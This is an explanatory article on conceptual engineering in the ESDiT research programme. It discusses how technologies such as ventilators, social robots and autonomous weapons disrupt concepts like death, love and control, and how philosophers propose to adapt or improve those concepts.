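# Conceptual engineering at ESDiT: improving or adapting the concepts that AI disrupts

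## What does it mean for a technology to disrupt a concept, and what is conceptual engineering?

Conceptual engineering is a branch of philosophy whose practitioners assess concepts and then introduce, revise, preserve or eliminate them. They ask what a word such as "responsibility" ought to mean, given what people need it for, whereas conceptual analysts try to find out what it already means. Since 2020 a group of philosophers, most of them at Dutch universities, has applied this approach to technology, because a new device sometimes leaves people without a settled way to describe or judge it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2023 textbook, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that looks and acts like a person, so that it is not obvious whether to class it as a person or as an inert machine.

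Much of this work comes from Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. The Dutch education ministry gave it €17.9 million through Gravitation, which funds ten years of fundamental research. It was the first philosophy project to win a Gravitation grant, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. The partners are the universities of Twente, Delft, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Wageningen and Leiden, and the University Medical Center Utrecht. Their own contributions bring the budget to €27 million, and more than 100 researchers were involved by 2024, according to the AcademicTransfer job advertisement *Research Programme Manager*.

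TU Delft's project description, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, centres the whole programme on conceptual disruption, in which technologies such as AI and geo-engineering challenge the concepts, including autonomy and responsibility, that ethicists would normally use to evaluate them. None of the programme's four research lines has conceptual disruption in its name. Three cover nature, society and the human condition, and the fourth draws the results together. TU Delft lists the project as active. The programme announced a PhD school on the subject in Utrecht for February 2026, 4TU.Ethics' *LC6 Conceptual Engineering, Social Disruption, and Technology*, and a conference in Wageningen for November 2026 with a track on conceptual disruption.

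### Engineering a concept

Herman Cappelen, one of the field's main theorists, describes conceptual engineering as assessing a concept and then ameliorating it, or improving it where it is deficient. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, takes the engineering metaphor more literally. People design, build and evaluate a bridge, then design repairs if it performs badly, and Chalmers thinks work on concepts follows the same loop. Chalmers also separates *de novo* engineering, which designs a new concept, from re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an old one. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) adopt this definition for a method of designing technology because, they argue, the concepts that engineers choose affect what they build.

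The standard example of amelioration is Sally Haslanger's 2000 essay on gender and race. Haslanger asked what concept of "woman" would serve people who want to understand and end injustice between the sexes, rather than what English speakers mean by the word. On the resulting definition, roughly, a woman is someone whom a society systematically subordinates, and singles out for this by bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. Many competent speakers would reject that as an account of what they mean, and Haslanger could accept this, because the definition should be judged by its usefulness for criticising society. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, credit the same essay with a proposal to replace "mother" and "father" with "parent", though it is far better known for its definitions of gender and race.

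Amelioration is not always political. For example, Kevin Scharp, a philosopher who has worked with ESDiT, has proposed replacing the concept of truth because the ordinary concept leads to paradoxes.

This literature also uses the terms *conception* and *function*. A conception is one precise way of spelling out a concept. John Rawls held that many people share the concept of justice but disagree over conceptions of it, such as his own "justice as fairness". A technology may unsettle a conception without unsettling the concept. Hopster and colleagues suggest, for example, that social media have multiplied conceptions of the democratic public sphere without giving anyone a reason to abandon the concept. The function of a concept is, roughly, what it allows its users to do, such as assign responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts have functions in any richer sense. Hopster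 and colleagues take no side, and assume only that concepts help people do things they want to keep doing.

### How the two subjects met

Conceptual engineers had written little about technology, while philosophers of technology had been revising concepts without calling it conceptual engineering. In *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022) present three cases of such revision. They argue that failing to recognise this as conceptual engineering was a missed opportunity, because people who know they are doing the same kind of work can share answers to the same questions of method.

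Guido Löhr and Jeroen Hopster brought the two groups together at an online workshop, *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies*, on 31 March and 1 April 2022. Its programme includes an early version of the thesis for which they became known, that conceptual engineers often aim to keep concepts working when circumstances change rather than to improve them. A workshop on conceptual engineering and AI followed in Delft in November. By then, the call for a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* was out. Its topics included when people should resist conceptual changes that technologies cause (ISPR, *Call*, 2022).

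The main statements appeared in 2023: Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's method, the textbook, and, in October, Hopster and Löhr's *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, which sets out their thesis in full. The special issue was complete in 2024, with seven articles on subjects ranging from trust in blockchain applications to the changing concept of nature. Its editorial, *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, 2024), presents conceptual engineering as both a response to disruption and an aid to ethical design.

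### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Hopster and colleagues define conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it. They distinguish three forms.

- A *conceptual gap* opens when no available concept fits a new phenomenon precisely enough for the purpose at hand. If doctors remove a baby from an artificial womb after forty weeks, "giving birth" is not quite the right description, since a birth involves two living beings and this event only one.
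- A *conceptual overlap* arises when two or more competing concepts seem to fit the same phenomenon. A social robot strikes people as animate even though they know that it is not.
- A *conceptual misalignment* occurs when a concept seems to fit but using it works against the values or goals of its users. Pöll finds one in talk of "trust" in blockchain applications, which tends to leave out the active but vulnerable position of the person who trusts.

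Misalignment is the hardest of these to detect because people go on talking fluently, and only ethical reflection reveals the problem. For example, it may come naturally to treat a humanlike robot as a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that doing so could damage people's ability to govern themselves.

The same case can fit more than one category in the typology. Social robots can illustrate an overlap between the animate and the inanimate, or a gap, if one thinks that intelligent machines deserve a moral standing modelled on neither reflective humans nor sentient animals. Hopster and colleagues admit that people will dispute which description suits a given case. They also point out that a disruption is always relative to somebody's existing concepts. A robot that seems to have agency would not much disturb a community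 that already attributes agency to artefacts. Concepts can also change without disruption, as when people began to speak of "genetic privacy" and "digital well-being" without first running into a gap or an overlap.

### Why uncertainty is the wrong test

The most developed criticism of this scheme, Marchiori and Scharp's *What is conceptual disruption?* (2024), came from inside the programme. They first presented the argument at an ESDiT colloquium three weeks after the 2022 workshop, and both contributed to the textbook chapter whose definition they reject. Their first objection concerns conceptual gaps, where no existing concept applies to a new phenomenon. A gap shows that people's stock of concepts is incomplete, but it does not challenge the meaning of any single concept.

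Marchiori and Scharp then consider Löhr's 2022 stipulation that a disruption interrupts people's habits of classification and so makes them unsure when a word applies. They object that classification is only one of the things concepts do. For example, quantum mechanics led some philosophers to doubt the law of classical logic that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". That doubt disrupted the concepts "and" and "or", which are not mainly used to sort objects into kinds.

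Marchiori and Scharp also argue that disruption does not require uncertainty. Their example is astronomers' discussion in the early 1990s of planet-like bodies that orbit stars other than the sun. By their account, a planet was by definition something that orbits the sun, so everyone agreed that these bodies were not planets, moons or anything else with a name. Astronomers needed a new concept, "exoplanet", but nobody was unsure. In fact, a working group of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) stated in 2003 that such bodies are planets, so the agreement was hardly universal. The example is a bad one, but the logical point still holds, because knowing that no concept applies is different from not knowing which one does.

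Marchiori and Scharp also argue that uncertainty is not sufficient for conceptual disruption. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. For a while nobody knew whether "faster than light" applied to them, until the team traced the result to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. No concept had been disrupted. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Löhr, whose stipulation concerns uncertainty about the conditions for using a word. The physicists knew what it would take for a particle to travel faster than light and were unsure only whether these particles had done so. Löhr's stipulation also requires an interruption. Marchiori and Scharp accept that their criticism may not apply to Löhr, who was fixing a term for one paper and not offering a general definition.

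They propose that a conceptual disruption is an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. "Normal functioning" means only the pattern of using a concept for certain purposes in certain situations. A conceptual *change* happens when people add a concept, drop one, or alter the principles that make a concept what it is. Disruption often leads to change but doesn't have to.

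The definition of disruption as interrupted functioning does not easily fit misalignment, which Marchiori and Scharp leave for later work. Hopster and colleagues describe misalignment as a case in which people's concepts keep functioning fluently, and this fluency hides the problem. So either misalignment is not a disruption, or "functioning" has to mean functioning *well* by some moral standard, which is more than a pattern of use.

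### Constitutive principles and conflicts

The proposal's central technical idea is the constitutive principle. A principle is constitutive of a concept if denying it gives others a defeasible reason to think that the speaker does not share the concept. For example, "Dogs are animals" is constitutive of the concept of a dog. If someone sincerely denies it, the listener has some reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect that the speaker means something else by "dog".

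Earlier philosophers would have called such principles analytic, meaning true by virtue of meaning. Marchiori and Scharp hold instead that a person can possess the concept without believing the principle, and that the principle can be false. For example, the everyday concept of time includes the principle that two events are either simultaneous or not, whoever is observing. Physicists know that this is false, but people still use the concept without harm because the error makes no difference at ordinary speeds.

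Constitutive principles can be false, so facts can contradict them. Marchiori and Scharp use this to explain what others call overlap, though they prefer the word *conflict*. Overlap itself is harmless, as when "brown" and "dog" both apply to a brown dog. A conflict exists when a known fact is inconsistent with the constitutive principles of one or more concepts, so it can arise even with a single concept, which has nothing to overlap with.

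They sort disruptions by the level at which they occur and by severity, which they measure by how urgently people need a conceptual change. Their classification comes to this:

| Level | Gap | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole conceptual scheme | Mild | Does not arise |
| Cluster of related concepts | Moderate | Severe |
| Individual concept | Moderate | Severe |

In a mild disruption, people lack a concept but know how to use the ones they have. In a moderate disruption, they are unsure how to use their concepts but can get by with a stopgap. For example, before lawyers had the concept of privacy, they used a mixture of autonomy, dignity, anonymity and confidentiality for some of the same purposes. In a severe disruption, no stopgap is possible because the available concepts contradict each other. For example, one cannot describe a patient, even provisionally, as both alive and dead.

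Disruptions can also spread from one level or concept to another. Social robots blur the concept of a person, which unsettles the concept of agency and, in turn, that of responsibility. Marchiori and Scharp call the direct effect first-order and the knock-on effects second-order.

### The case of Pluto

Until the 1990s, as Marchiori and Scharp reconstruct it, people understood a planet as a body that orbits the sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it round, and belongs to a small class. The third principle was tacit. Then better instruments revealed large numbers of Pluto-like objects in the Kuiper belt, the region beyond Neptune. These objects orbited the sun and were round, so they were all planets by the first two principles, but this conflicted with the third because there were far too many of them.

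In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted to redefine "planet" so that a planet also had to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit of debris. Eight bodies met this requirement and Pluto did not, which resolved the conflict. But the new definition left a gap. Astronomers could say only that Pluto and similar round bodies orbiting the sun were *not* planets, which grouped them with comets and irregular rocks. The IAU filled the gap with a new concept, "dwarf planet".

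Marchiori and Scharp use this sequence to match disruptions with remedies. Conflicts call for re-engineering an existing concept, or sometimes abandoning it, while gaps call for de novo engineering, which creates a new concept. They find the same sequence in the history of the mechanical ventilator and the concept of brain death. This would explain why Hopster called that case an overlap and Löhr called it a gap, as each was describing a different stage.

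The match is a useful rule of thumb, but Marchiori and Scharp say that the sequence need not hold everywhere, and their own taxonomy gives a reason for caution. They describe a gap at the level of an individual concept as a defect that stops the concept from expressing something it should, and the obvious remedy for a defective concept is to repair it, not to invent another. The severity grades are also rough. The grid puts the quarrel over Pluto in the same class as uncertainty over whether a patient is dead, though Marchiori and Scharp add that the grades are indicative and depend on which concepts are at stake.

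Astronomers could have resolved the conflict in more than one way. Hopster and colleagues, who use the same case, point out that the IAU could have accepted that the solar system has hundreds of planets, giving up the principle that planets are few and keeping the rest. Diagnosing a conflict shows that some principle must be given up, but choosing which one requires a view about what the concept is for and someone with the authority to decide. Astronomers had a professional body that could vote on the question, but no comparable body exists for "person" or "responsibility".

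The case also bears on an objection that P. F. Strawson raised against Rudolf Carnap in 1963. Strawson argued that a philosopher who replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one merely changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Hopster and colleagues concede that the IAU changed the subject, since "planet" now picks out a different set of objects. They deny that this was pointless, because the new subject was the better one for astronomers to discuss. That is a good answer for planets, but it is less clear that it works for moral concepts. Someone who asks who is responsible for a death may be right to feel cheated by an answer to a related question instead.

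### An objection about disruption itself

Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, also criticizes the reliance on uncertainty, but on different grounds. Lane writes about social disruption, the wider upheaval in practices and norms that often accompanies conceptual disruption, and mainly criticizes an account by Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel. They start by observing that moral routines can change without being disrupted, much as the refrigerator ended ice deliveries without leaving anyone puzzled. In a disruption, they argue, people lack sufficient reason to settle what they ought to do, and so begin an inquiry that is often antagonistic, costly and personally risky.

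Lane replies that heated disagreement is how healthy moral inquiry normally makes progress, so it cannot be a sign of breakdown. Lane draws on the philosophy of science, where Imre Lakatos held that competition between rival theories drives progress, and Philip Kitcher that a diversity of views keeps a community from getting stuck. In ethics, Elizabeth Anderson has argued that people with an emotional stake notice morally relevant facts that detached people miss. Lane adds that the account treats disruption as a sum of individual uncertainties, when it should be something that happens to a community as a whole.

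Lane's alternative draws on Wittgenstein. Lane argues that people can argue productively only if they already share a great deal in how they judge, including what counts as a reason and what counts as applying a rule in the same way as before. Lane calls this "deep agreement" and takes social disruption to be its collapse. One of Lane's five tests for any account of disruption is that it should explain how a technology causes its disruptive effects, and Lane concedes that the deep-agreement account has difficulty with this test. The account also gives no means of anticipating a disruption. Lane grants that a plain shortage of reasons is disruptive in an ordinary sense, since it can stop people from doing things that badly need doing, so the disagreement is partly about which phenomenon to call disruption.

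The difference still matters for conceptual engineering. By Lane's standard, the dispute over Pluto looks like healthy inquiry, because astronomers who disagreed about planets still agreed enough on what counts as evidence to debate and vote. People need that much common ground to assess a proposal to redefine a word. Where a technology has destroyed it, conceptual engineers would have no shared standard for judging one definition better than another.

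## Is the aim to improve concepts or to keep them working?

Lane's worry about shared standards would matter less if conceptual engineers only had to show that people can go on using their concepts for the same purposes as before, rather than that a new definition is better than the old one. Hopster and Löhr argue that this more modest aim is common when technology prompts the work. They accept that Haslanger, Scharp and Kate Manne, who reworked the concept of misogyny, set out to improve deficient concepts, but they deny that these examples are typical of the field. In their abstract for the 2022 workshop, *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies*, they distinguish ameliorators, who judge the existing concepts undesirable, from adapters, who judge them unstable.

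Hopster and Löhr argue that when a technology brings new artefacts, practices, norms or beliefs, some of these disrupt people's concepts by creating a gap, an overlap or a misalignment. If nobody responds, the concepts get worse at telling people how to classify things and how to act, which Hopster and Löhr call regress. People introduce, revise, drop or defend concepts to prevent this. Nobody has to find fault with the concepts first. The question of whether an AI system is an agent or an object comes up because the system exists, even if everyone was content with both concepts before.

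Adapters try to keep a whole repertoire of concepts working. Concepts depend on one another, so a change to one can unsettle the rest. For example, people who extend "love" to relationships with robots must either say that robots have intentions or accept that love does not require intentions. Hopster and Löhr describe adaptation as bringing such a system back into equilibrium.

They call adaptation and amelioration "partly overlapping, yet orthogonal aims". Orthogonal here means that success at one does not determine success at the other. A new concept can restore lost guidance, bring a moral gain, or do both. Adaptation can respond to a disruption or anticipate one. It can also mean preserving a concept against pressure to change it.

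### Brain death

Hopster and Löhr's main example comes from medicine, and the people involved did not think of themselves as conceptual engineers. *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* recounts that until the middle of the twentieth century, people recognised death by the end of breathing and heartbeat. When one stopped, the other soon followed, so nobody had to choose between them. The mechanical ventilator separated them. By the 1960s it could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely without significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether these patients were alive, whether surgeons could take their organs, or whether switching off the machine would be killing or letting die.

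Marchiori and Scharp set out the possible combinations in a series of tables, which reduce to this:

| Patient | Breathes unaided | Heart beats | Brain active | Old concept | New concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alive | Alive |
| On a ventilator, brain working | No | Yes | Yes | Conflict | Alive |
| On a ventilator, brain activity lost | No | Yes | No | Conflict | Dead (brain-dead) |
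| Breathing and heartbeat stopped | No | No | No | Dead | Dead |

The second row shows a weakness in this reconstruction. Marchiori and Scharp suppose that, under the old concept, anyone who did not breathe unaided was dead. *When does life end?* recounts how ventilators came into use during a polio epidemic in Denmark. But nobody thought a conscious polio patient was dead just because they needed help to breathe. The confusion was about patients in the third row. This suggests that the state of the brain already affected who was considered dead before anyone wrote it into a definition.

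Hopster and Löhr compare how the distinction between the living and the dead worked at three times. At t1, before the ventilator, it worked well enough. At t2 it failed for a new group of patients. At t3 doctors had the concept of brain death, along with rules for treating brain-dead patients, and the distinction worked again. The repertoire of concepts at t3 was better than at t2, but not obviously better than at t1, when there were no such patients and the new concept would have had no use. Hopster and Löhr add that no individual concept improved, because "alive" and "dead" could go on applying as before, since the new concept dealt with the difficult cases.

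Whether that last claim is true depends on what happened to the concept of death, which members of the programme disagree about. Hopster saw an overlap in 2021 and Löhr a gap in 2022, and their joint paper follows Löhr. Marchiori and Scharp find the same sequence as with Pluto, a conflict and then a gap. On their account, ventilated patients counted as dead by the test of breathing but not by the test of heartbeat, and experts resolved the conflict by defining death through brain activity instead. Doctors then had no name for dead patients whose hearts were still beating, and "brain death" filled this gap. They needed a name urgently because organs deteriorate quickly once the heart stops, which made these patients the best organ donors.

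Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, rejects the first half of this story. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed the concept of brain death for comatose patients. Van de Poel holds that the committee explicitly refrained from redefining death, and that any wider change in what "death" means was an unintended consequence. Van de Poel also cites a 1957 case in which anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII whether an unconscious patient whose circulation depended on artificial respiration was dead. The Pope left the question to the medical profession, which suggests to van de Poel that the question concerned only a medical concept of death.

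The history fits neither account neatly. The French physicians Mollaret and Goulon described the condition in 1959 and named it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. So doctors had a concept for these patients nine years before the Harvard report, the reverse of the order that Marchiori and Scharp propose, though they say they are idealising a complex history. The Harvard committee opened its report by stating that its primary purpose was to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, which is hard to describe as refraining from redefinition. Even if a new criterion leaves the meaning of "death" unchanged, as Van de Poel could reply, doctors were now to call some patients dead whom they would not have called dead before. Hopster and Löhr's claim that the old concepts carried on unchanged is therefore too strong, at least within medicine.

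They also write that the new concept resolved the ambiguity. This is only partly true, because doctors had rules to act on at t3 but the question of who is dead was still open. *Defining Death Anew* describes three camps in the debates of the 1970s. One accepted brain death only where the entire brain had been destroyed. Another thought the death of the cerebral cortex was enough, so a patient could be dead while still breathing unaided. The middle camp, whose view American law later adopted, required the whole brain, including the brain stem, to have stopped functioning. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* includes a further objection, that a brain-dead patient's body can go on regulating itself as an organism. It also describes a summit on medical practices that may have contributed to lawsuits over brain death.

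### Robot love

In the second case, Hopster and Löhr were anticipating a disruption. They imagined companies selling sophisticated "love robots" and asked whether a person and such a robot could love each other. On a behaviourist conception, which they attribute to David Levy, a robot that speaks and behaves as a human lover does is a genuine lover. On an intention-centred conception, whether it is one depends on what goes on inside it, including its emotions and motives. Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank hold this view and argue that existing robots do not meet its conditions.

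At one point Hopster and Löhr write that conceptual engineers might follow Nyholm and Frank in favouring a *behaviourist* understanding. This must be a slip, because their summary table lists the resolution as preserving an intention-centred conception, and they have just argued that it is the robot industry that would gain from the behaviourist one.

Preserving the concept of love takes moral argument, because the fact that people now think love involves intentions gives them little reason to keep thinking so once a rival conception becomes convenient. Nyholm and Frank's reason is that someone too attached to a robot to look for a human partner may end up with a poorer life. That is a claim about what is good for people, and someone who wants to improve the concept could make it too.

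### Is adaptation just amelioration?

The obvious objection is that adapting a concept is improving it for new conditions. Once ventilators existed, the old concepts met doctors' needs poorly, and the new concept met them better. Assessing a concept and then improving it is what Cappelen meant by conceptual engineering.

In response to an anonymous reviewer, Hopster and Löhr grant that preventing regress is a kind of improvement, but say it differs from the kind other conceptual engineers have in mind. They say the improvement is to the conceptual scheme as a whole, and that one can see it only by considering how circumstances and needs have changed.

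Part of this disagreement is verbal. Some philosophers reserve "amelioration" for the pursuit of justice and use "explication" for the pursuit of exactness. *Explication or Amelioration?* criticizes this split. In that narrow sense, brain death was hardly amelioration. But Hopster and Löhr use the word for moral, epistemic and metaphysical gains, and being able to tell the dead from the living again is an epistemic gain. Their focus on the whole repertoire of concepts doesn't separate improving concepts from keeping them working either, since they say that people can ameliorate a repertoire by replacing some of its concepts with better ones.

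A better defence of the distinction is to ask whether the new concept would have helped people before anything changed. Manne's concept of misogyny would have been useful in 1900, because the treatment of women that it describes already existed. The concept of brain death would have been useless then. A fault in the old concept justifies Manne's, while a change in the world justifies the concept of brain death, so the two revisions differ in what prompts them and in the baseline against which they are judged.

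The methods also differ somewhat. Someone adapting a concept has to find out what it did for people before the disruption, whereas someone ameliorating it can propose a purpose it never served, as Haslanger did. Preservation differs the most, because someone who defends an existing concept denies that it is deficient, so "improvement" is the wrong word for what they are doing.

However, the two aims seem to share the same ultimate standard. Hopster and Löhr assign a normative aim to each of their cases: protecting patients' rights, human wellbeing, and, in the case of language models, holding developers accountable. They also follow the philosopher Jared Riggs in understanding a concept's function as whatever matters to us about it in a given context. Deciding which function to keep then means judging what ought to matter, as ameliorators also do. In *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*,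 Veit and Browning (2026) instead divide the field by standard, into a naturalist kind and a moral kind that often conflict. Adaptation does not fit neatly into either kind, because someone who sets out to keep the concept of death working still has to decide what to do if the most accurate classification of a patient is not the most humane one.

### Whose concepts, and working for whom?

Anyone who speaks of keeping "our" concepts working assumes that they worked for everyone. *Socially disruptive technologies and epistemic injustice* (Hopster 2024) gives reason to doubt this. Philosophers call it hermeneutical marginalisation when a society's concepts are skewed so that some people cannot properly make sense of their own experience or convey it to others. The usual example, from Miranda Fricker, is that women had no term for sexual harassment until the 1970s. The existing concepts caused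 little trouble for the men who harassed them. Someone who took those concepts as the baseline to maintain would have preserved an injustice.

Hopster argues that overlaps and misalignments, like gaps, can marginalise people, and that a technology may increase the epistemic resources of some groups while reducing those of others. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a repertoire is degrading. For brain death, Hopster and Löhr describe the aim as protecting patients' rights. But van de Poel notes that the Harvard committee also meant the concept to answer questions about transplants, at a time when taking organs from a living patient was considered immoral and illegal. That served surgeons and people waiting for organs, but relatives may have gained less. According to *A diagnostic illusory?*, research on brain death and vegetative states finds that both families and professionals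 struggle to make sense of patients who are neither fully alive nor unambiguously dead.

Hopster has since moved further from treating disruption as something to repair. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) hold that disruption is a burden and in that narrow sense counts against a technology, but that it may still lead to significant social and moral progress. Restoring the earlier equilibrium could then be a mistake, and we could find out only by assessing that equilibrium morally.

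### Concepts that resist disruption

Björn Lundgren, who spoke at the 2022 workshop, would rather prevent disruptions than repair them. In *Undisruptable or stable concepts* (2024), Lundgren argues that people can design concepts that withstand new technology, moral criticism and counterexamples. The paper's example is the definition of information security in Lundgren and Möller's *Defining Information Security* (2017). Roughly, information is secure for a stakeholder when everyone has exactly the access to it that is appropriate given that stakeholder's needs. The definition mentions no particular technology that could become obsolete. It also withstands the objection that what is secure for an intelligence agency may leave citizens' data insecure, because it defines security relative to a stakeholder.

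The drawback is that new problems move from the definition to its application, as Lundgren conceded in the workshop abstract. Technology can still change what counts as appropriate access. Applying the same approach to death shows how serious this drawback can be. If doctors in 1960 had defined a dead person as someone whom it is appropriate to treat as dead, ventilators could not have disrupted the definition, but it would not have helped the doctors decide whether a particular patient was dead. Abstraction protects a concept best where people can decide separately how to apply it, as a company can when it decides who may read which files.

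Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026), in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, think that a concept can survive pressure by changing as well as by staying stable. They contrast Plato's Form of the Good, a fixed standard that covers every case in advance, with the Confucian idea of *ren*, or goodness. When students asked what *ren* was, Confucius gave each a different answer, telling a talkative one that it meant being hesitant to speak. Both kinds of resilience come in degrees and show only under strain, so a concept that nobody has challenged may be adequate without being resilient. Marchiori and Sta. Maria treat resilience as a property of concepts and adaptation as one way engineers could produce it. They leave open whether resilience is desirable. An unjust concept can be resilient too, so the question of whom a concept serves also arises here.

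### Do the arguments against amelioration reach adaptation?

If adaptation and amelioration share a standard, they may also share weaknesses. In *What's Wrong With “Conceptual Amelioration”?* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Dror (2026) criticizes philosophers who try to make the world more just by changing concepts. Dror argues that they often have no plausible account of how the change will come about, that they overstate how much social change depends on conceptual change, and that their attention to meanings risks distracting them from thinking about justice.

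The first charge is weak against the brain-death case, where a profession had the authority to adopt a new concept and a pressing reason to do so. It applies fully to robot love. Philosophers would be defending a conception of love against an industry with money and advertising, and Hopster and Löhr do not explain how the philosophers would win.

The charge of overstating the power of concepts applies less to adapters, because in their account social change usually comes first and people then have to adapt their concepts. Preservation even fits a related argument by Antony, in *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, that people can bring about progressive change with the concepts they have always had. But Hopster and Löhr say that arguments for conceptual change go together with arguments for social change, and to that extent they need concepts to make a difference.

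The charge of distraction is the most serious one for adaptation, because talk of restoring a function can make a moral choice look like maintenance. In the same 1957 address in which Pius XII declined to say whether ventilated patients were dead, he said that doctors could stop artificial respiration in hopeless cases, since nobody has a duty to use extraordinary means to prolong life. That answered whether doctors could switch off the machine without any new concept of death. It did not help surgeons who wanted to transplant a heart, because they could not take one from a living patient.

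## How does the choice of a concept change what engineers build?

Philosophers who defend a conception of love against the robot industry can only try to persuade people, but those who work with engineers can influence the product itself. *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) sets out a method for doing so. It builds on Design for Values, which translates moral values into technical requirements. Design for Values began in the ethics of technology and was strongly influenced by Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and others developed in computer science from the early 1990s.

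Designers who use the method draw up a value hierarchy with three levels. The top level is a value, such as privacy. The middle level consists of norms, which state what the value means in a particular setting, for example that only the staff treating a patient may read the patient's file. The bottom level consists of requirements that an engineer can build and test, such as a login system that checks which staff are treating which patients.

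Engineers can build different things for the same value, depending on how they understand it. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven point out that someone who thinks democracy is mainly about voting will build secure voting technology, while someone who thinks it is mainly about contesting decisions will build ways for people to get information and protest. Designers already knew that a value can have several conceptions, but they had no general method for choosing one. They tended to pick from the conceptions in the literature without asking whether they needed a new one.

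### What a speaker is committed to

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven compare conceptions by their *inferential roles*, meaning what someone who says one thing ought to accept as a result. They write X → Y when whoever says X ought to accept Y. For example, someone who says that Yantha is responsible for a drone's bombing of innocent people ought to accept that Yantha was in control of the drone. A conception of control then has to specify what else follows from "Yantha was in control".

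On this view, two conceptions share a topic if they fulfil the same function. Rawls's principles of justice and a rival set can both assign rights and duties, so they are conceptions of the same thing. A definition on which "just" means "hot" cannot do that, so it changes the subject. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven think most of their method would still work with a different theory of meaning.

### Two conceptions of control over weapons

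Their worked example is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could properly be held responsible for what such weapons do. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven trace this conclusion to a conception they call operational control:

- A is responsible for outcome O → A is in control of O.
- A is in control of O → A can affect O causally, or could do so at some earlier time.

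Johannes Himmelreich keeps the first line and changes the second. On Himmelreich's conception, *robust tracking control*, A is in control of O only if O tracks A's decisions. This means that there is an order A can give such that O would happen if A gave it and would not happen otherwise, in all relevantly similar situations. The resulting hierarchies differ only at the bottom:

| Level | Operational control | Robust tracking control |
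| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Norm | A person controls the outcome | A person controls the outcome |
| Requirement | That person can causally influence the outcome | The outcome follows that person's decisions |

An engineer who accepts the left-hand column cannot build an autonomous weapon, because its autonomy rules out direct human influence on the attack. Under the right-hand column, the engineer may build one as long as tests show that its effects reliably follow orders.

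The definition of operational control is too weak to support the first of these verdicts. An officer who launches a weapon could have kept it on the ground, and so was able to affect the outcome at an earlier time. Sparrow's conclusion requires the stricter condition of direct influence while the weapon is operating. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven mention direct control in their discussion but leave it out of the definition. The stricter condition doesn't fit every ordinary use of "control" either. Veluwenkamp and colleagues observe that miners speak of controlled explosions, although nobody can intervene once the process has started.

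Robust tracking control is less permissive than it looks. Suppose a weapon destroys a radar station whenever an officer orders it to, but on one mission in a hundred it also mistakes a bus for a military vehicle. The loss of the station tracks the officer's order, but the deaths on the bus do not, because in most similar situations the same order would have harmed nobody on a bus. So the officer did not control the deaths and, by the first line, is not responsible for them. The deaths would track the order if only missions with a bus in the same place and the same light counted as relevantly similar, but with a detailed enough description, almost any accident would. The conception therefore works best for what a weapon does predictably, but people are most likely to want someone to answer for its accidents.

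The requirement is also necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. A weapon that meets it removes an obstacle to holding someone responsible, but does not establish that anyone is responsible.

### Three phases

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven follow Amie Thomasson's pragmatic approach to choosing between conceptions. Under this approach, the best conception is the one that best fulfils the function the concept ought to have in a given context. They divide the work into three phases.

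In the *discovery phase*, conceptual engineers find out what a concept currently does. One way is to start from a central example. Miranda Fricker did this for blame, starting with the case in which a person who has been wronged tells the wrongdoer so, with feeling. Fricker concluded that the purpose of such blame is to make the wrongdoer see things partly from the victim's point of view, and then showed how blaming oneself or a third party derives from it. The other way is genealogy, which explains a concept through its history, sometimes a partly fictional one. Genealogy works better when a concept has no central example, or when the needs that gave rise to it have since disappeared.

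In the *justificatory phase* they ask whether the concept should have that function. The test depends on the concept's place in the hierarchy. If the concept belongs to a norm, they check it against the value above. Control, for example, matters here because of responsibility, so having control should make someone a suitable candidate for being held responsible. If the concept is the value at the top, they have to ask directly whether its function is worth designing for. They may also decide to drop a concept, as Elizabeth Anscombe proposed in 1958 for the moral "ought", which she thought made no sense without belief in a divine lawgiver.

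In the *constructive phase* they look for a conception that fulfils the chosen function, and they have three options:

- *Conserve* a current conception. Scharp, for example, would keep the ordinary concept of truth for everyday purposes, where its paradoxes do no harm.
- *Create* a new one. It helps to list the ways of failing at the function, such as the ways in which people can lack control of a machine, or to add and remove commitments from an existing conception.
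- *Convert* a conception from another context.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven warn that creation can be mistaken for conversion. "Digital trust" and "e-health" consist of familiar words, but the combinations have no settled meaning, so someone has to work out what follows from calling a system trustworthy in this sense.

### Freedom on a social network

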